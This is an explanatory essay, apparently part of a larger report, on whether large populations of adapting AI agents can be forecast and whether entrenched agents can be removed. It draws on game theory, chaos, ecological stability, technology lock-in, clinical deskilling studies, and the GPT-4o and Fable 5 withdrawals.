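Researchers can reduce this problem by assigning whole communities instead of individuals, as Shirado and Christakis did with their separate networks. But few communities on a large platform are really separate. The recommender may also connect them. If developers retrain one model on everybody's choices, even people with no friends in the treated group will eventually receive suggestions influenced by that group.

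In a rare controlled experiment with real users, Twitter showed some users posts in chronological order and others a personalised feed. It found that the personalised feed amplified political messages, especially those of mainstream right-wing parties. But many of the posts in the chronological feeds came from people who had personalised feeds themselves, so the recommender also influenced the comparison group.

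Comparing the same people before and after a new system's release avoids some of these difficulties but creates others. ChatGPT became available in many countries at once, and other events since then may also have changed how people speak, vote or work. A synthetic control, which combines several comparison cases into one, helps only if AI did not affect those cases. Yakura and colleagues therefore avoided choosing comparison words that were similar in meaning to the words they studied, because ChatGPT might have affected those too. Unaffected comparisons are much harder to find for broader social habits such as honesty or trust, and they become harder to find each year as more people use AI or read what it has written.

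Better records would help even without a perfect comparison group. Pedreschi and colleagues want researchers to have data on what a recommender suggested, how people responded and when the company retrained it. For example, researchers could then measure how the variety of people's purchases changed after each retraining. Platforms hold most of this information but rarely release it. The European Union's Digital Services Act may give approved researchers more access, but Pedreschi and colleagues say it is unclear how this will work. As a partial substitute, *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* suggests putting real data or a real recommender inside a simulation and observing the feedback loop there.

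## Can a large population of adapting agents be analysed?

As a population of agents grows, predicting exactly what it will do gets much harder, but predicting the likely range of outcomes can get easier. Results from computer science, game theory and ecology rule out particular kinds of analysis under particular assumptions. In practice, the biggest obstacle is often that nobody has complete records of what the agents did.

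### Finding an equilibrium

Economists often predict a group's behaviour by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose at random and use each move a third of the time. If one played rock more often, the other could win more often by playing more paper. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with a finite number of players and moves has at least one equilibrium, but his proof doesn't provide a fast way to find one.

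*The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) compared this task to a search that seems very hard. The search takes place in a maze of numbered rooms joined by one-way corridors, where each room has at most one way in and one way out. A walker starts in a room with a way out but no way in. The walker can never return to an earlier room, because that room would need another way in, so the path must end somewhere. But the only obvious way to find the end is to walk there. If each room number has 100 binary digits, the maze can have 2¹⁰⁰ rooms, and a computer that visited a billion rooms a second might need 40 trillion years.

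PPAD is the class of problems that can be turned into this search. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that any such maze can also be turned into a game whose equilibrium reveals the end of a path. A method that quickly solved every game would therefore quickly solve every maze. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, though nobody has proved that it doesn't. In lecture slides, Daskalakis (2017) credits Chen and Deng with extending the result to two-player games. PPAD also includes the problem of finding prices that balance supply and demand in a market, as Goldberg (2011) describes in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*.

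The result applies to agents as well as to the people studying them. If agents always learned to reach an equilibrium quickly, a researcher could find one quickly by simulating them, but such a fast method probably doesn't exist. So in some games agents won't reach an equilibrium in any reasonable time, and a forecast that assumes they have will be wrong.

But this result is about the hardest games, and doesn't show that typical games, or the ones agents play in real markets, are hard. Computers can quickly find an equilibrium between two players whose interests are completely opposed, as in rock-paper-scissors. Other kinds of structure also help. Suppose 100 agents each choose between two options. In general, each agent could have a different payoff for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of choices, so writing the game down would take more than 10³² numbers. If each agent's payoff depends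 only on its own choice and how many others choose each option, 20,000 numbers are enough. Shopping agents play this simpler kind of game when they choose between two suppliers whose prices depend on how busy they are.

Even in these simpler games, finding an exact equilibrium can be hard. But researchers have efficient methods for finding approximate equilibria, in which no agent could gain more than a small amount by switching strategies. An approximate equilibrium is good enough for most forecasts, since nobody knows every agent's payoffs exactly.

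With a fast method for finding equilibria, an analyst would still have to work out which one the agents will reach. When Flint Ashery and colleagues had agents choose from ten letters, agreement on any of the ten would have been an equilibrium. The letter each group chose depended on how its agents reacted to early failures, which an analyst couldn't infer from the payoffs alone.

### Learning that never settles

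Agents that keep learning may never reach an equilibrium, even one that is easy to calculate. *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007) discusses a 2002 demonstration of this by Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, who used a version of rock-paper-scissors. Each player gradually shifts towards moves that have done well. If one starts to favour rock, the other learns to play paper, so the first turns to scissors, and they keep adjusting to each other. The pattern may be simple or chaotic, depending on the strategies they start with.

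In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every round, an initial error of one part in a million becomes as large as the quantity being forecast after about 20 rounds. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately would extend the useful forecast by only ten rounds.

Average results can stay predictable even when agents' learning is chaotic. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* explains that players in its zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, still earn their equilibrium payoffs on average over time. The paper also studies a population whose members have closely aligned interests. Their learning can become chaotic too, but they keep failing to coordinate and use shared resources inefficiently, so their average results are worse than at equilibrium.

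Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, investigated how common such behaviour is. They generated random games for two players with 50 moves each, using a learning rule that roughly matches how people learn in experiments. Each player keeps a score for every move:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + average payoff the move would have earned

The player then chooses each move with a probability proportional to e^(β × score). A larger α makes players forget faster. An old result loses half its influence in about 7 rounds if α is 0.1, and in 69 rounds if α is 0.01. A larger β makes players favour high-scoring moves more strongly.

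Players usually settled when their interests were opposed and they forgot quickly, but usually didn't when their payoffs were unrelated and they had long memories. In the most complex cases, a player might almost never use a move for a long period, with a probability as low as 10⁻⁷², and then suddenly use it often.

When chaos is simple, an observer can still make some predictions by finding similar moments in the past and seeing what happened next. Galla and Farmer argue that this fails when the chaos is complex enough, because no realistic amount of data would contain a close match. But they could still estimate from a few numbers whether a game was likely to settle. Payoffs in the chaotic games also followed a recognisable pattern, changing little for a while and then fluctuating in bursts, as prices do in financial markets.

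The problem gets worse with more players. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, derived a condition for learning to settle when payoffs are unrelated and each player has a very large number of moves:

α/β > √(e(p − 1))

Here p is the number of players and e is about 2.718. If β is 0.01, players must forget at least 1.6% of their past scores every round when there are two players, 4.9% when there are 10, and 16% when there are 100. Large groups therefore settle only if their members have short memories.

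Otherwise, the outcome depends on the players' interests. Learning mostly became chaotic when these conflicted, but when they agreed it settled on one of several outcomes, depending on the starting point, much as groups of language models settle on different conventions. That outcome may be a poor one. According to *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game* (2026), players learning in a game based on a physics model of disordered magnets generally fail to find the best available strategies.

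These results don't show that real agent populations are usually chaotic. The payoffs were random, whereas people design markets and workplaces to make some outcomes attractive. The simulations by Sanders and colleagues had only two to five players because larger games needed too much computer memory. Their conclusions about large groups therefore come from theory. Language models also adapt differently from these simulated players. As Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, a model's internal settings usually stay fixed while it interacts. It responds to its current context and starts with extensive knowledge from training. In the naming game, most of the models soon reached agreement.

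Behaviour that never settles can also be regular. Frey and Goldstone (2013), in *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning*, had groups of people play a game that rewarded them for thinking exactly one step ahead of the others. The groups fell into stable cycles instead of reaching an equilibrium, and someone who noticed the cycles could have used them to make useful predictions.

### Stability in large networks

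A population that has settled may still be unable to recover from a small disturbance. The ecologist Robert May studied this problem in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (1972). Gardner and Ashby had suggested that randomly connected systems are stable only up to a critical number of connections, and May found a formula for that limit.

Suppose an ecosystem has S species, and a proportion C of all pairs affect each other. The effects are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Each species also limits its own fluctuations with a strength of 1, as when a growing population runs short of food. May showed that a large system of this kind is almost certainly stable if

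σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is greater than 1.

The square root appears because random effects partly cancel. Each species receives about SC influences, some raising its numbers and others lowering them, so their combined strength grows with the square root of SC. Once this combined strength exceeds the strength of self-limitation, some disturbances grow instead of dying out.

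The table shows the largest stable σ if a tenth of all pairs affect each other.

| Members | Links per member | Limit on interaction strength (σ) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 10 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | about 100 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | about 1,000 | 0.032 |

Interactions among 10,000 members must therefore be ten times weaker than among 100, because each member has more links. If each member had only ten partners, the limit on interaction strength would stay at about 0.32 whatever the size of the population. The limit is tightest when every member affects every other, as agents may do through a shared market price. For 10,000 members it is then 0.01.

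Stronger self-limitation also helps. Jacquet (2016) gives a version of the formula that replaces the 1 with a measure of self-limitation, so doubling this measure allows interactions to be twice as strong. For an AI agent, self-limitation might come from a budget that forces it to buy less after heavy spending.

Tropical forests and coral reefs contain many species with many connections and still persist, which challenges the pessimistic reading of May's result. The Allesina Lab, an ecology research group, says this conflict started a fierce debate that has never ended. The usual reply is that real networks aren't random. Allesina and Tang (2012) extended May's formula to different kinds of relationship in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*. They found that predator-prey relationships make a network more stable, while competition and mutual benefit make it less stable.

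An example with two members shows why. Suppose foxes reduce the number of rabbits, while rabbits allow the number of foxes to grow. An increase in rabbits then leads to more foxes, which bring the number of rabbits back down. With self-limitation, the disturbance dies out however strongly the two affect each other. If each member instead increases the other, as the two booksellers' programs did, a disturbance dies out only if these effects are weaker than self-limitation.

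Allesina and Tang showed that networks of predators and prey can be stable at any size if each pair is tightly coupled. But stability became less likely when they made the networks more realistic by giving them the structure of a real food web or including many weak interactions.

These formulas also assume that members react continuously and without delay. In the earlier example of the shopping agents, customers and prices were related like rabbits and foxes, since more customers raised a supplier's price and a higher price drove customers away. The swings in both could still grow because all the agents reacted an hour late and at the same time. A population of agents may therefore be unstable even if the same relationships would make an ecosystem stable.

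May's result concerns small disturbances around a steady state. An unstable system leaves that state, but it may move to another one or start to cycle rather than collapse. Ecosystems have also had a long time to lose unstable combinations of species, while most combinations of AI agents are new. The formula is therefore a good reason to limit how many agents can strongly affect one another, but it can't provide a safe maximum population. Even a rough estimate would require measuring how strongly real agents affect each other, and few outsiders have the records to do this.

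### Incomplete records and changing behaviour

Each company usually keeps its own agents' records. Suppose every agent has a different owner, and investigators obtain records from a random half of the owners. They would see both sides of only a quarter of the dealings between two agents, and every step of about 3% of the tasks that pass through five agents.

Ferrarotti and colleagues say that populations of agents may be "black boxes within black boxes", because people may understand neither the individual models nor the interactions between them. It is also hard to attribute an outcome to one agent when each agent's actions change what the others do.

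Records can also go out of date quickly. In Anthropic's experiment on conflicting orders, groups running Sonnet 4.6 usually failed to reach a truce, while groups running Mythos 5 nearly always did. Someone relying on years of detailed records of the older model would have badly misjudged the newer one. Owners also change their agents' instructions and tools, sometimes without telling anyone outside the company.

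Studying a population can also change what it does. A classic example is the El Farol problem, named after a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded. If everybody believes a forecast that the bar will be empty, they will all go and make the forecast wrong. Agents could react the same way to a public forecast of prices or waiting times, and much faster than people.

Forecasters can sometimes allow for how people react to a forecast. Suppose 100 people read the forecast, and predicting x visitors causes 100 − x of them to go. A forecast of 20 brings 80 people, but a forecast of 50 brings 50 and is correct. To find that number, the forecaster has to know how people will react, and their reactions may change once they learn how the forecast works.

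Secrecy and updates are practical limits, unlike the mathematical results above, and shared records (discussed in a later section) could reduce them. AI agents are easier to study than people in one respect. Ferrarotti and colleagues point out that researchers can replay an interaction, change one agent's instructions and see what happens differently. Researchers can't do this with human events such as bank runs. But an accurate replay requires the original model, instructions, tools and data, which outsiders seldom have.

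### Predictable averages

A forecaster can predict what most agents will do without knowing what each one will do. Suppose each agent independently has a 60% chance of choosing supplier A. In a group of 100, the share choosing A will be between about 50% and 70% in 95% of cases. In a group of 10,000, that range narrows to about 59% to 61%. The share is easier to predict in the larger group, even though many more individual choices are involved.

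This advantage depends on agents making different mistakes. If the correlation between any two agents' choices is just 0.01, the range for 10,000 agents widens to about 50–70%, the same as for 100 independent agents. A million agents would be no more predictable. A shared model or instruction could easily create a correlation this large, so a forecaster has to measure the correlation between agents before relying on a population's size.

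Agents may also react to what most others are doing. Mean-field models deal with this by replacing all the separate influences on an agent with their average. De Marzo and colleagues' formula for conformity can be used in this way. A group stops changing, on average, when the majority that agents see produces a majority of the same size:

m = tanh(βm)

As before, m is one option's lead and β is the strength of conformity. If β is 0.5, the only solution is an even split. If β is 1.5, an even split is unstable, and the group moves towards a split of about 93% to 7%. The formula doesn't predict which option will win from an even start, because small random differences decide this, but it does predict that a lopsided result is much more likely than an even one. Averaging the two possible results would give a forecast of 50–50, which is one of the least likely outcomes.

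Flint and colleagues successfully predicted how groups would behave from the responses of single models, which gives this approach some experimental support. However, the task was very simple, and every agent in a group used the same model.

In *Parasitic Masquerade*, Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2026) built a more complicated mean-field model of people and machines. Its four groups are expert users, casual users, cooperative machines and "extractive" machines, which exploit what people tell them. Only people can observe the environment directly, so machines have to learn about it from them. The model treats members of a group as alike, so it needs only 16 influences, one for each group's effect on each group, including itself. Tracking every pair of individuals in a population of 10,000 would require about 100 million.

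People in the model need mental effort to investigate the environment, and they need less as their knowledge grows. Someone who starts with little knowledge may therefore never begin investigating. Under the same settings, a group of casual users can stay at a low or a high level of knowledge, depending on where it starts. If the information they receive becomes variable enough, some of them get past the initial effort, and the group suddenly jumps to the high level.

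A high level of knowledge isn't always a good sign. In the scenario that Hu-Bolz and Stovold call parasitic, casual users appear to learn a lot, and their uncertainty falls further than in the healthy scenario. But they have mostly taken their beliefs from the machines instead of investigating for themselves. Average knowledge alone doesn't reveal this dependence, so Hu-Bolz and Stovold run the model again with the influence between people and machines removed.

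The paper usefully shows that similar averages can have different causes, but it is not evidence that real users have become dependent in this way. Hu-Bolz and Stovold chose the strength of each influence rather than estimating it from data. They created the parasitic scenario by increasing the machines' influence on casual users and reducing how much those users learn from experts. They acknowledge that the model doesn't explain how machines become extractive.

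Mean-field models also work badly when a few members matter much more than the rest. In May 2010, for example, one trader sold 75,000 futures contracts, far more than the average trader. A model can give such a trader a separate role, but only if its designers know that the trader exists.

### A sociology of machines

Researchers can also look for patterns in group behaviour without building a complete mathematical model. Sociologists can learn how crowding or inequality affects a city without following every resident. Ferrarotti and colleagues build on work by Rahwan and colleagues, among others, to propose a "sociology of machines" that concentrates on how AI agents affect one another.

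Some researchers borrow from an old debate in psychology about whether character or circumstances explain what people do. For a language model, character is what it learned in training, and circumstances include its instructions, its previous conversations and the agents around it. To measure how much each matters, researchers could put one model in several kinds of group, then put several models in the same kind of group. Both parts are necessary because, in experiments by Flint Ashery and colleagues, agents with no initial bias still formed biased groups.

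Ferrarotti and colleagues also want to measure how information moves between agents. Suppose agent B uses two words equally often, so an observer has one bit of uncertainty about its next word. If agent A's previous word predicts B's next word 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so A's word provides about 0.53 bits of information. Researchers could calculate this for thousands of pairs without reading every conversation.

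But the calculation can't show that A influenced B. Both agents might have the same model, or might have read the same news a moment apart. Hu-Bolz and Stovold avoided this type of measure because people and machines in their model respond to a shared environment. They instead removed a connection and ran the model again, which gives better evidence of influence. Ferrarotti and colleagues also call for experiments that change one part of a group and measure the effect on the rest. The information measure would be most useful for deciding which connections to test.

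Ferrarotti and colleagues address two objections to the proposal. The first, from La Malfa and colleagues, is that current groups of language models lack important features of multi-agent systems, and that researchers should use the field's established methods instead of inventing new ones. Ferrarotti and colleagues reply that groups need study whatever their design. The second objection is that models with similar training will behave alike. Ferrarotti and colleagues answer that even identical models can produce different group outcomes when their histories or connections differ. Both points can be true. Agents that share a model may usually be easy to predict, but more likely to fail together.

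The proposal is a research plan with no new experiments. Its best support comes from studies that have found simple patterns, such as De Marzo and colleagues' formula for conformity. Nobody yet knows how many such patterns will hold in populations whose agents run on different models, use tools and pursue their owners' interests.

### When a simulation deserves trust

Simulations can include details that mathematical models leave out. Researchers can run them with the same AI models that companies have deployed, whereas a simulation of people can only imitate human behaviour. But using deployed models doesn't make the rest of the simulation realistic. Emergence World's crime totals, for example, are not forecasts for a real town or company.

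A trustworthy simulation should predict events that its designers didn't use to build it. They might adjust it using records from January to June, then compare its forecasts with what happened from July to December. It should also do better than a simple rule, such as assuming that next week will be like this week, because most weeks are alike and a complicated simulation can seem impressive for that reason alone.

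A simulation should reproduce unusual days as well as average ones. If it matched only the average number of errors, it might miss the days on which correlated agents all failed. Researchers should therefore compare the simulation with the real population on how often large failures occur, how long they last and whether they affect many owners at once.

A simulation that matches past records may still mispredict the effects of a new rule. Two simulations may reproduce the same prices, one because agents collude and the other because customers rarely compare offers. They would predict different effects from a rule that hid competitors' prices from sellers. A small trial of the rule in a real market could show which simulation was more accurate. If a trial is not possible, a past rule change might provide a similar test.

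Researchers should also vary details they chose for convenience. The timing of decisions, for example, determined whether the shopping agents' price swings grew. If a simulation updates every agent at the same moment because this is easier to program, it may produce a crisis that wouldn't happen in reality. Researchers should repeat the tests when a new model replaces the old one.

Forecasts of rare disasters are the hardest to check. Suppose a simulation estimates a 1% chance of a crash each year. If it is right, there is about a 90% chance of no crash in ten years, but there would still be a 35% chance of this if the true yearly risk were 10%. A decade without a crash would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower estimate. Researchers can check the simulation's predictions of smaller, more frequent disturbances, but a real crash may start differently from these.

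### Which questions remain answerable

Analysts can realistically forecast each agent's exact actions in a small population with known, fixed rules, such as the two booksellers' programs, and perhaps in a larger population that settles quickly. If agents keep adapting and small differences grow, exact forecasts soon fail, even with excellent records. Adding agents makes exact forecasts harder because there are more instructions, histories and reactions to know.

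The likely range of outcomes can remain predictable at any population size if researchers know how agents respond to one another and how correlated their behaviour is. Some populations will have two or more separate ranges, as with the group that follows the majority to one side or the other. A forecast can still be useful if it identifies each range. The forecast's accuracy will depend more on how often owners change their agents than on how many agents there are.

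Early warning is possible when a population approaches instability gradually. In the example of the two suppliers, price gaps shrink only while k, the size of each gap relative to the last, is below 1. A gap takes about 10 rounds to shrink to a tenth of its original size if k is 0.8, and about 45 rounds if k is 0.95. An observer who noticed gaps shrinking more slowly could act before k reached 1. But an update that changed k from 0.8 to 1.2 overnight would give no warning, and neither would a single enormous order. Gaps can also shrink more slowly for harmless reasons, so some warnings will be false.

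Finding the cause of an event such as a market crash depends mainly on records. In a chaotic population, removing almost any agent would change the exact course of events, so a single replay that removed one agent and avoided the crash would prove very little, and investigators would need many replays. If the crash happened in 60 of 100 runs with the agent and in 5 of 100 without it, they would have good evidence that the agent made the crash more likely. They may also find that no single agent mattered much, and that the cause was a shared model or a market rule.

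A large population doesn't prevent this kind of investigation if detailed records exist, as they did for the 2010 crash.

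## Can an established agent population be undone?

People can usually remove a system if they are willing to accept the losses, but those losses tend to grow as others come to depend on it. *Entrenchment* is a state in which this dependence has made the losses from removing or replacing a system very large. The best-known AI withdrawals of 2025 and 2026 involved models that were very new or had a ready substitute, so they are weak evidence of how hard it would be to remove agents that a whole economy relied on.

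### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology only before they know what it will do. Technology Liberation Front (2018), a technology policy blog, quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow. In his example, people in 1908 could still have changed the car's design and use fairly easily, but they couldn't have predicted the air pollution it would cause.

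Once a technology is established, the obstacle to controlling it is partly political. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology, and those with an interest in keeping it then obstruct attempts to control it.

Agent populations may make the early part of the dilemma worse, because some of their effects appear only in large groups. In Anthropic's queue experiment, for example, a single agent's requests might have caused no trouble. But some problems are discovered while they are still easy to fix. The two booksellers' spiral was visible within days, and one price change ended it. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome. He wanted governance that could adapt as evidence arrived.

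### How one protocol wins

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), by the economist Brian Arthur, shows how a market can get stuck with one technology. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), sets out the basic model in detail.

Suppose companies choose, one after another, between two protocols that let their agents deal with other companies' agents. Half the companies value protocol A at 10 and protocol B at 6, and the other half value them the other way round. Each company that adopts a protocol adds 0.5 to that protocol's value for later companies, because it gives them one more company to deal with.

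If A has a adopters and B has b, a company that prefers B will still choose A when

6 + 0.5a > 10 + 0.5b, or a − b > 8.

The table shows how much more A is worth than B to each kind of company.

| A's lead in adopters | To companies that prefer A | To companies that prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4 | −4 |
| 8 | +8 | 0 |
| 9 | +8.5 | +0.5 |
| 100 | +54 | +46 |

Once A leads by more than 8, every newcomer chooses it, even those who would have preferred B at the start. Each new adopter then increases the lead, so B never recovers. The same happens in reverse if B gets ahead.

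Until then, the order in which companies arrive decides the outcome. If each newcomer is equally likely to prefer either protocol, each arrival shifts the lead by one toward the protocol that company prefers. One protocol gets 9 ahead after 81 companies on average, and each protocol wins half the time. Someone who knew every company's preferences, but not the order of arrival, could predict that one protocol would take over but not which.

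The winner may also be the worse choice in the long run. Suppose all companies initially value A at 10 and B at 9, but A gains 0.5 in value with each company that adopts it, while B gains 1. The first company chooses A and all the others follow. After 20 adopters, A is worth 20 to the next company. B would have been worth 29 if everyone had chosen it, but with no adopters it is still worth 9.

Small incentives don't help once the market has tipped. If A leads by 100 in the first example, a subsidy of 40 for each newcomer that chooses B changes nothing, because without it even companies that prefer B are 46 better off with A. A subsidy of 55 attracts every newcomer to B and, if it continues, drives A out. With a subsidy of 50, newcomers follow their own preferences, but only until chance pushes A's lead above 108 or below 92. After that, they all choose the same protocol again. Arthur therefore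 warns that a government trying to keep both technologies in use can maintain only a precarious balance.

A government could instead pay each newcomer just enough to choose B, whichever protocol the newcomer preferred, and reduce the payment as A's lead shrank. Reversing a lead of 100 would take 109 newcomers and cost about 2,900 in total. Reversing a lead of 1,000 would cost about 254,000, or 86 times as much. In this model, waiting while A's lead grows makes reversal much more expensive, though the cost remains finite.

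A coordinated change can also succeed where incentives for individuals fail. Arthur describes an island where drivers can choose either side of the road. Once nearly everyone drives on the left, paying a few people to drive on the right would be useless and dangerous. But in 1967, after years of preparation, Sweden moved all its traffic from the left to the right in one night.

Some markets don't tip to a single protocol. If only the first six adopters added value, they could add at most 3 to a protocol's value, too little to outweigh a difference of 4 in preference, and both protocols would survive. Easy translation between protocols would also weaken lock-in, since companies could deal with A's users without adopting A. AI agents might make translation easier by writing the connecting software themselves.

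### Software that depends on other agents

Jedlička points out that lock-in often depends less on a technology's quality than on coordination, money already spent, organisations' routines and even minor accidents. Arthur's model covers only some of these factors.

A company can come to depend on the platform its software runs on or on the supplier of its computers. Research on cloud computing has found that customers struggle to leave when systems don't work together or when one supplier owns the interfaces. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) argues that coding agents could create a similar dependence at an earlier stage, when a company relies on particular AI models and tools to produce its software. The company might then need its coding agents even to build their replacement. This is a plausible extension of the cloud research, but it doesn't show how many companies are in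 this position.

Agents may also become tuned to one another. Owners adjust instructions until one agent's output suits the next, so a replacement that is better in general may not work with the existing agents. Suppose a new agent has a 5% chance of being incompatible with each agent it works with. It has a 63% chance of working with all nine others in a group of ten, but only an 8% chance of working with all 49 others in a group of 50. If every agent had the same owner, that owner could replace them one at a time, finding and fixing each problem.

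Nobody seems to have measured how common such incompatibilities are. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment with stubborn agents, once the stubborn agents were removed, the others kept the opinion they had adopted, so removing agents may not remove their effects. Reinstalling an old model may be impossible too. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), OpenAI removed a frequently updated version of GPT-4o from its developer service on 17 February 2026. Developers could still get a fixed copy from November 2024, but OpenAI had not released one that matched the removed version, so anyone who had tuned other software to that version could not go back to it.

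### Skills that people stop using

If people lose the ability to do a job, an organisation can't simply hand that job back to them when its agents fail. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can help by marking suspicious areas on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced this kind of AI in late 2021. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards.

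Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, gives several reasons for caution. The study was observational, and it is unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random. The later group contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and this should have favoured that group. But other differences between the groups may have gone unmeasured, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas per patient hardly changed.

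A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and counted the patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
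| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they were using AI was statistically significant. Once the AI was removed, their results, adjusted for differences between patients, were almost the same as before they used it.

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. But some of the less experienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the final phase, so the trial could have missed a modest loss.

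The medical evidence is still limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Doctors in both countries still performed every examination themselves. An agent that takes over a whole job could have a larger effect, since people would stop practising and newcomers might never learn the skill.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why people might keep delegating as results get worse. The benefit of each method is the quality of the result divided by the effort it takes, plus an Arthur-style gain from using the same method as others. Suppose that doing a task yourself gives a quality of 0.95 for an effort of 1, while delegating it gives 0.9 for an effort of 0.2. Quality divided by effort is then 0.95 for doing it yourself and 4.5 for delegating. If widespread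 use spreads errors and weakens people's ability to check them, the quality of delegated work might fall to 0.6, but the ratio for delegating would still be 3.

This matches Christiano's prediction that people could lose the ability to correct the systems they use. But if we divide quality by effort, halving the effort counts as much as doubling the quality. That may be reasonable for routine emails, but few patients would accept surgery that took half as long and failed much more often.

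### Competitors that keep their agents

A company that knows how to operate without agents may still be unable to afford giving them up. If it did so alone, it could lose customers to cheaper rivals, as in Critch's production web scenario.

It is unclear how strongly this pressure would keep companies using agents. Customers might prefer a company with human staff, or the savings from agents might be small. A law that bound every company in an industry would remove the disadvantage of being the first to stop using agents, although foreign competitors might still benefit.

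### Attachment to one model

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it the default model in ChatGPT. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed most users' access to the older model. Thousands of people protested online, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with this hashtag from nine days in August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. Some users had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building routines around them. One called it a partner in a creative business and described its sudden removal as a huge blow. Posts that complained about losing the choice of model were more likely to mention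 users' rights.

The posts show that people can depend on a particular model even when the company offers one it considers better. They came from only 381 accounts whose owners had joined a public protest, so they aren't evidence of how ordinary users felt.

OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to change how they worked and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. In January 2026 it announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users protested again, but this time the company went ahead (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Fortune*, 2026).

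By then, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). This figure may understate demand, because OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as the default and restored it only for paying customers. Users' attachment delayed the removal by about six months but didn't prevent it.

### Why dependence makes analysis harder

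Collingridge expected people to understand a technology better by the time it became hard to change. Entrenchment of AI agents can prevent that understanding, because unaffected comparison groups disappear as agents spread.

Suppose doctors found adenomas in 28% of patients before AI arrived, and now find them in 30% with AI and 22% without it. A trial started today would show a gain of 8 percentage points from AI, although the detection rate is only 2 points higher than before AI arrived. Zhou reports that Budzyń and colleagues raised the possibility that this happened in earlier trials. A review of 44 randomised trials had found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. Lost skill might explain part of that gap, but Zhou points out that this is hard to judge without checking how each trial was designed, including whether the doctors working without AI had used it before.

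An organisation could instead remove its agents for a while and see what happens. This is easy when the agents are new. A hospital that has just started to use scheduling agents could switch them off for a month and ask its human schedulers to take over. Five years after those schedulers left, the same test could force the hospital to cancel operations. The result would also be misleading, because it would mostly reflect the disruption of having no schedulers. To find out how well the hospital could run without agents, managers would have to hire and train people first, then run a much longer trial.

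Entrenchment can therefore keep a harmful system in place by making it hard to gather evidence of the harm. Managers won't pay for a costly removal without good evidence that the agents do harm, and they can't get that evidence without removing the agents. Records, simulations and accidents such as outages can help, although a short outage has the same flaw as the one-month test.

### What the reversals involved

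In June 2026 the American government showed that it could get an advanced model withdrawn quickly. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and the more tightly restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June, then suspended both worldwide three days later. Moon (2026), in *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reported that Anthropic was complying with a government order that cited national security. The order restricted access by foreign nationals, according to Happy Mag's *Anthropic's most powerful AI is back after an 18-day shutdown*. Anthropic had no practical way to check the nationality of millions of users at once, so it cut off everyone.

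Schenck (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* that Fable 5 became available again globally on 1 July. Happy Mag adds that Anthropic had introduced new safeguards against misuse in hacking, while access to Mythos 5 remained largely limited to vetted organisations working on cyber defence.

This case is good evidence that a government can stop a commercial AI service when one company controls access to it, but weak evidence that anyone could undo an established agent population. Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, hardly long enough to build much around it or lose the skills it replaced. They could also return to the models they had used the week before.

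A pause in training tests entrenchment even less. It can be expensive for the developer, but customers can't yet depend on an unreleased model. The developer is showing restraint at the stage when Collingridge thought change was easy.

GPT-4o is a better test, since some people had used it for well over a year and organised their work around it. But OpenAI replaced it with another model and kept ChatGPT running, so most users could carry on with similar tasks, even if some found the new model worse. Removing every chatbot from their workplaces would have been a much larger change.

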